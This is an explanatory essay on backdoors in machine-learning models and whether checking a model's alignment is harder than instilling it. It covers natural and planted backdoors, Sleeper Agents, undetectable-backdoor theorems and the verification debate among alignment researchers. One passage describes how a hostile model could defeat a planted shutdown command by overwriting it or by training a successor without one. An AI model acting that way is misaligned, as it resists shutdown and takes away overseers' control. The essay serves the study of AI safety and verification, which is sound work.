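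Every model tested had at least one natural backdoor, and there were 315 in total. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9 percent of the picture caused about 94 percent of 50,000 test images to be assigned to the same wrong class. The patch was a fifth of the size of a planted trigger used for comparison. In a model that judged whether film reviews were favorable, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the model's judgment from positive to negative for 90 percent of the test reviews.

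Tao and colleagues found these triggers by deliberately searching for them. They grouped 20 kinds of planted backdoor from earlier research by how they worked, then built detectors to search ordinary models for anything similar. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65 of the 315. This is a reason to be wary of relying on tools tuned to planted cases, though the comparison favors the new detectors because the total of 315 counts only what they found.

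Most of the natural backdoors seem to have come from the composition of the training data. Retraining the models to resist such triggers removed the backdoors in the study and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points.

These results show that a trigger can exist without anyone designing it, but we can learn little from them about hidden motives. A film-review classifier doesn't reason about being trained or plan to act when it sees the word "tomatoes". Its triggers were also easy enough to produce that an automated search found them, whereas a deceptively aligned model would have a reason to avoid reacting to anything testers were likely to try.

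The sycophantic models are closer to the case that worries safety researchers, because they are language models and their training data contained no examples of agreeing with a wrong answer. But Africa and Mani chose the data to produce that habit, and they knew which questions would reveal it. The experiment also didn't require the models to hide anything or reason about their training.

### How likely is the hazard?

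Planted backdoors show that a hazard is possible, but not how probable it is. A deceptive motive can cause harm only if it forms, survives safety training and escapes detection. *Sleeper Agents* deliberately created such a motive and tested whether it survived safety training. Suppose that half of all deceptive motives would survive. If every training run produced one, half of all models would still have one after safety training. If one run in a thousand did, one model in 2,000 would. Neither the experiment nor the theorems can show which rate is closer to the truth, because both start with a backdoor that someone has added.

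This objection is correct, and it also applies to much of the evidence from contests and audits. That evidence is still useful because it shows that safety training sometimes failed to remove planted motives and auditors sometimes failed to find them. Developers therefore have more reason to worry about how often such motives form than they would if either method had always worked.

The frequency of deceptive motives also affects how a developer should interpret an alarm. If such motives are very rare, most alarms will be false even when the detector is good, as with the flagged models in the TrojAI example. To measure the frequency, researchers would have to search ordinary models for motives that nobody planted, but they have tested the reliability of their search tools mainly on planted ones.

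## If planting is easier than finding, is alignment harder to check than to instill?

Alignment may be harder to check than to instill, but the results on backdoors don't show it. The argument that they do starts from two claims that are mostly sound:

1. Anyone who trains a model can cheaply plant a hidden behavior in it.
2. Finding a hidden behavior can be infeasible, even for an inspector who has every weight.
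3. Therefore, it is harder to confirm that a model has good motives than to give it good motives.

This argument is a reconstruction, and researchers who work on the theorems generally claim less. Goldwasser and colleagues come closest to making it. They describe their findings as decisive negative results for current forms of accountability in outsourced training, and conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume it may have a backdoor. That conclusion is about what a buyer can learn about a seller's model, and it doesn't mention motives. Or Zamir, one of the researchers, also told Quanta Magazine that the team didn't want people to conclude they shouldn't use machine learning.

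The first step is true, at least for simple behaviors. The second is true of some models, if the cryptographic assumptions hold. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson cautions that others have since found technical issues with the 2022 paper that need more work to resolve. The third step doesn't follow from the first two.

### Planting a behavior and instilling a motive

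The argument compares how hard it is to find a bad behavior with how hard it is to plant one, then draws a conclusion about how hard it is to instill a good motive. But planting a bad behavior and instilling a good motive are very different tasks. Snoogle only needs its classifier to approve a few altered applications, while a developer who wants an aligned model needs it to behave well in situations that nobody has foreseen.

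Snoogle can also test its work by signing an application, running the model and seeing whether the decision flips. If it doesn't, Snoogle can fix the backdoor and try again. Researchers who plant backdoors also test them. Hughes and colleagues checked whether their backdoors were any good as well as whether they could recover the triggers.

A developer has no such test for good motives. Aaronson points out that any model a reputable company releases will presumably have told its testers that it loves humans and wants only to help, and a deceptively aligned model would say the same.

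Suppose 99 out of 100 training runs produce good motives and no test can identify the exception. Instilling good motives is then easy, but checking for them is hard. If only one run in 100 succeeds and no test can identify it, both are hard. The theorems and contests would look the same in either case, so we can't use them to determine which case we are in.

A fairer comparison would be with planting a *good* behavior. Aaronson suggests that a developer could hide a shutdown command, such as "ROSEBUD456", so well that even the model couldn't find it by examining its own weights. The developer could test this command just as Snoogle tests its trigger. But Aaronson adds that an undetectable backdoor can still be removable. A hostile model could run itself inside a program that overwrites anything resembling a shutdown command, or train a second model with the same goals and no such command.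 The developer would have planted a good behavior in a model whose motives were still bad.

A critic in the forum discussion of *Sleeper Agents* similarly asked readers to imagine that researchers had fine-tuned a model to be nice in certain situations. If later training failed to remove the niceness, this would show that a planted behavior can persist, but not that the model had become good in general.

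Much of the planter's advantage comes from knowing one fact, such as the trigger or secret key. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* that a developer who discovered the trigger could presumably use it to train the behavior away. An honest developer has no secret key but does have the training record. Eric Neyman of ARC has asked whether every training run has a short summary that would be as useful as the whole record for working out what the model does.

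Aaronson offers a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption. The "training record" is a long number x, and the "model" is the remainder when bˣ is divided by N, where b is fixed and N is the product of two large primes. Anyone who has x can easily compute the corresponding remainder for any other base. A short digest of x would work just as well, but nobody knows how to compute one without factoring N. If real training were like this, a developer might have to keep the entire record to retain its advantage over an outside inspector.

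### One behavior against all of them

An auditor does have a harder job than a planter in one respect, because a planter needs only one hidden behavior to work, while an auditor who wants to certify a model must rule out every harmful one.

Help from other models reduces this disadvantage but doesn't remove it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike imagines a language model that writes an entire code base. People would miss many of the bugs, but if a second model pointed to a possible bug, they could judge much more easily whether it was real. He sees this as an example of the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. An auditor could use the same method to confirm that a model misbehaves, because a working trigger is a short and convincing proof. But a list of confirmed bugs doesn't show that there are no others.

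Christiano raised a version of the question of whether there could be a short proof that a model never misbehaves. It is now known as the no-coincidence conjecture, and Aaronson describes it for neural networks. Suppose a network with random weights reads 40 bits and returns 20 numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Call an output catastrophic if all 20 numbers are negative. Any one input has about a one in a million chance of producing such an output, and there are about a trillion inputs, so we should expect about a million catastrophic outputs. A network with none would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something about its structure explained it.

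The conjecture is that every network with no catastrophic inputs has a short certificate, an explanation that an efficient checker could use to distinguish it from a random network with 99 percent confidence. Finding the certificate might still be infeasible.

Aaronson is skeptical, because he thinks that when such a network has no catastrophic inputs, the reason may usually be totally inscrutable. He and his student John Dunbar have so far worked out only which kinds of random network the question makes sense for. (Networks of ordinary ReLUs don't qualify, because deep ones tend to give nearly the same output for every input.) So even for untrained networks with a precisely defined kind of failure, nobody knows whether safety can always be certified.

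### Worst cases and ordinary models

A proof that some models defeat every efficient inspector doesn't show that the models people train do. A blog note, *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, separates three problems that are easy to confuse:

- deciding whether an arbitrary network has any input that produces a bad output
- deciding whether an adversary has tampered with the process that produced a network
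- deciding whether a network from an ordinary training process has an input that produces a bad output.

The note proves that the first problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network with a single hidden layer of ReLUs. The puzzle is to choose whether each letter is true or false so that every statement in a list, such as "A or B or not C", is true. Each letter becomes an input, which adds the most it can to the network's total only if it is exactly 1 (true) or −1 (false). Each statement becomes a unit that subtracts from the total if the statement is false. The total can reach the threshold only if some choice of inputs makes every statement true, so a fast method for finding bad outputs that worked on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

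The 2022 theorems concern the second problem. According to the note, this problem ignores whether the model already had backdoors before anyone tampered with it. An honest developer's problem is closer to the third. The note describes the third problem as conjectured to be easy but gives no argument.

NP-hardness is weak evidence that trained models are hard to check, because ordinary training isn't designed to encode logic puzzles in a network's weights. Engineers also routinely solve very large puzzles of this kind when they check chip designs, even though no known method is fast in the worst case. But a trained network doesn't have to be a worst case to be too hard for auditors' current methods.

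A developer can also choose a kind of model that is easier to check. Christiano and colleagues found that for decision trees of polynomial size, run-time detection of backdoors is strictly easier than learning the tree from examples. This is the reverse of what the argument would lead us to expect, so the relative difficulty of the two tasks depends on the kind of model. But nobody knows how to make a small decision tree hold a conversation or write software, so developers may have to give up some capability to get a model they can check.

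### The debate over verification

AI safety researchers have argued about a broader version of this question: whether checking a piece of work is easier than producing it. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, traces much of his disagreement with Christiano to this point. If checking is generally easy, people can hand alignment research to AI systems and keep only the good results. Wentworth thinks Christiano is almost certainly wrong that checking is generally easy.

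Part of his evidence comes from the objects in his own house. He expects that if he picked one at random, such as a keyboard or a chair, and researched it in depth, he would find flaws that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. He expects alignment research from AI systems to have hidden flaws for the same reason.

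Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that this argument misses the actual claim, which is that checking is *easier* than producing. He said a buyer who overlooks a refrigerator's flaws would have even more trouble building a better one. Mark Xu, a co-author of the run-time detection paper, said that Wentworth had misdescribed the view of Christiano, who doesn't think checking is generally easy.

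These replies are convincing about refrigerators, but the claim that checking is easier than building gives limited comfort about an AI's motives. If checking for deception is easier than building an aligned model but still beyond anyone's ability, a developer can't certify the model. Wentworth made a similar point in his answer to Xu. He argued that one property is enough to block the plan if people's survival depends on it and they can't verify it, and his first example was strategic deception.

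Xu answered that strategic deception covers many different features, some of which people can verify. Developers could also use the simpler kinds of deception they catch to estimate how often their training produces deceptive models, and then change the training or stop. Another commenter guessed that Xu would put the chance that selecting against detectable deception is enough at more than 30 percent, and that Wentworth would put it at less than 5 percent. Xu said that with present understanding such selection probably adds very little. He was optimistic more because he saw a decent chance that training wouldn't produce much deception in the first place.

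Another exchange in the same discussion bears on the comparison with cryptography. Wentworth imagines an AI giving him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for his long-term values. He couldn't check it, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly. A commenter replied that this isn't a computational problem at all, let alone a hard one. Nobody can write down a procedure that would solve it, even with unlimited computing power.

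Aaronson sees the same obstacle to proving that an AI "will be nice", and suggests that stating this claim mathematically may be most of the problem. The theorems about backdoors don't address this obstacle because they start from an exact definition. The inspector in those theorems lacks only computing time, while an auditor of motives would first have to decide what to compute.

If nobody can say exactly what a good motive is, developers will have trouble training a model to have one as well as checking whether it does, so this difficulty doesn't clearly make checking the harder task. One participant in Wentworth's discussion was more hopeful about training, arguing that human values come mostly from data rather than complicated built-in rules, so an AI could learn them the same way. He also thought it much easier to judge whether a situation is good than to bring it about. His opponent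 doubted this, because people often can't tell whether their own big decisions, such as changing jobs, were good ones.

### What a buyer can conclude

Still, if a model comes from an untrusted source, neither good behavior in tests nor an inspection of the weights can by itself certify that the model has no hidden behavior. Because of the signature backdoor, testing can't certify any classifier whose inputs are long enough to carry a signature. The proofs about inspection cover only particular kinds of network, so some method might work on every ordinary transformer. But certification requires a guarantee, and no existing inspection method has one for ordinary transformers.

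The buyer therefore needs information that isn't in the model. In *On Trust*, Goldwasser (2024) recommends verifying training as it happens instead of relying on audits afterwards.

A commenter on Schneier's *Undetectable Backdoors in Machine-Learning Models* (2022) argued that the only real countermeasure is to ensure that whoever trains the model has no reason to cheat. He compared these models to the mortgage-backed securities behind the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Cryptographers had shown that a seller could concentrate bad mortgages in some of the securities without buyers being able to tell, even if every mortgage was correctly valued. He admitted that the incentive to cheat can be nearly impossible to remove, for instance when an insider at a credit card company trains the fraud detection system.

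Another reader thought that biases nobody knows about are a bigger problem than biases someone adds deliberately. Verified training and honest trainers would do little about the unknown ones.
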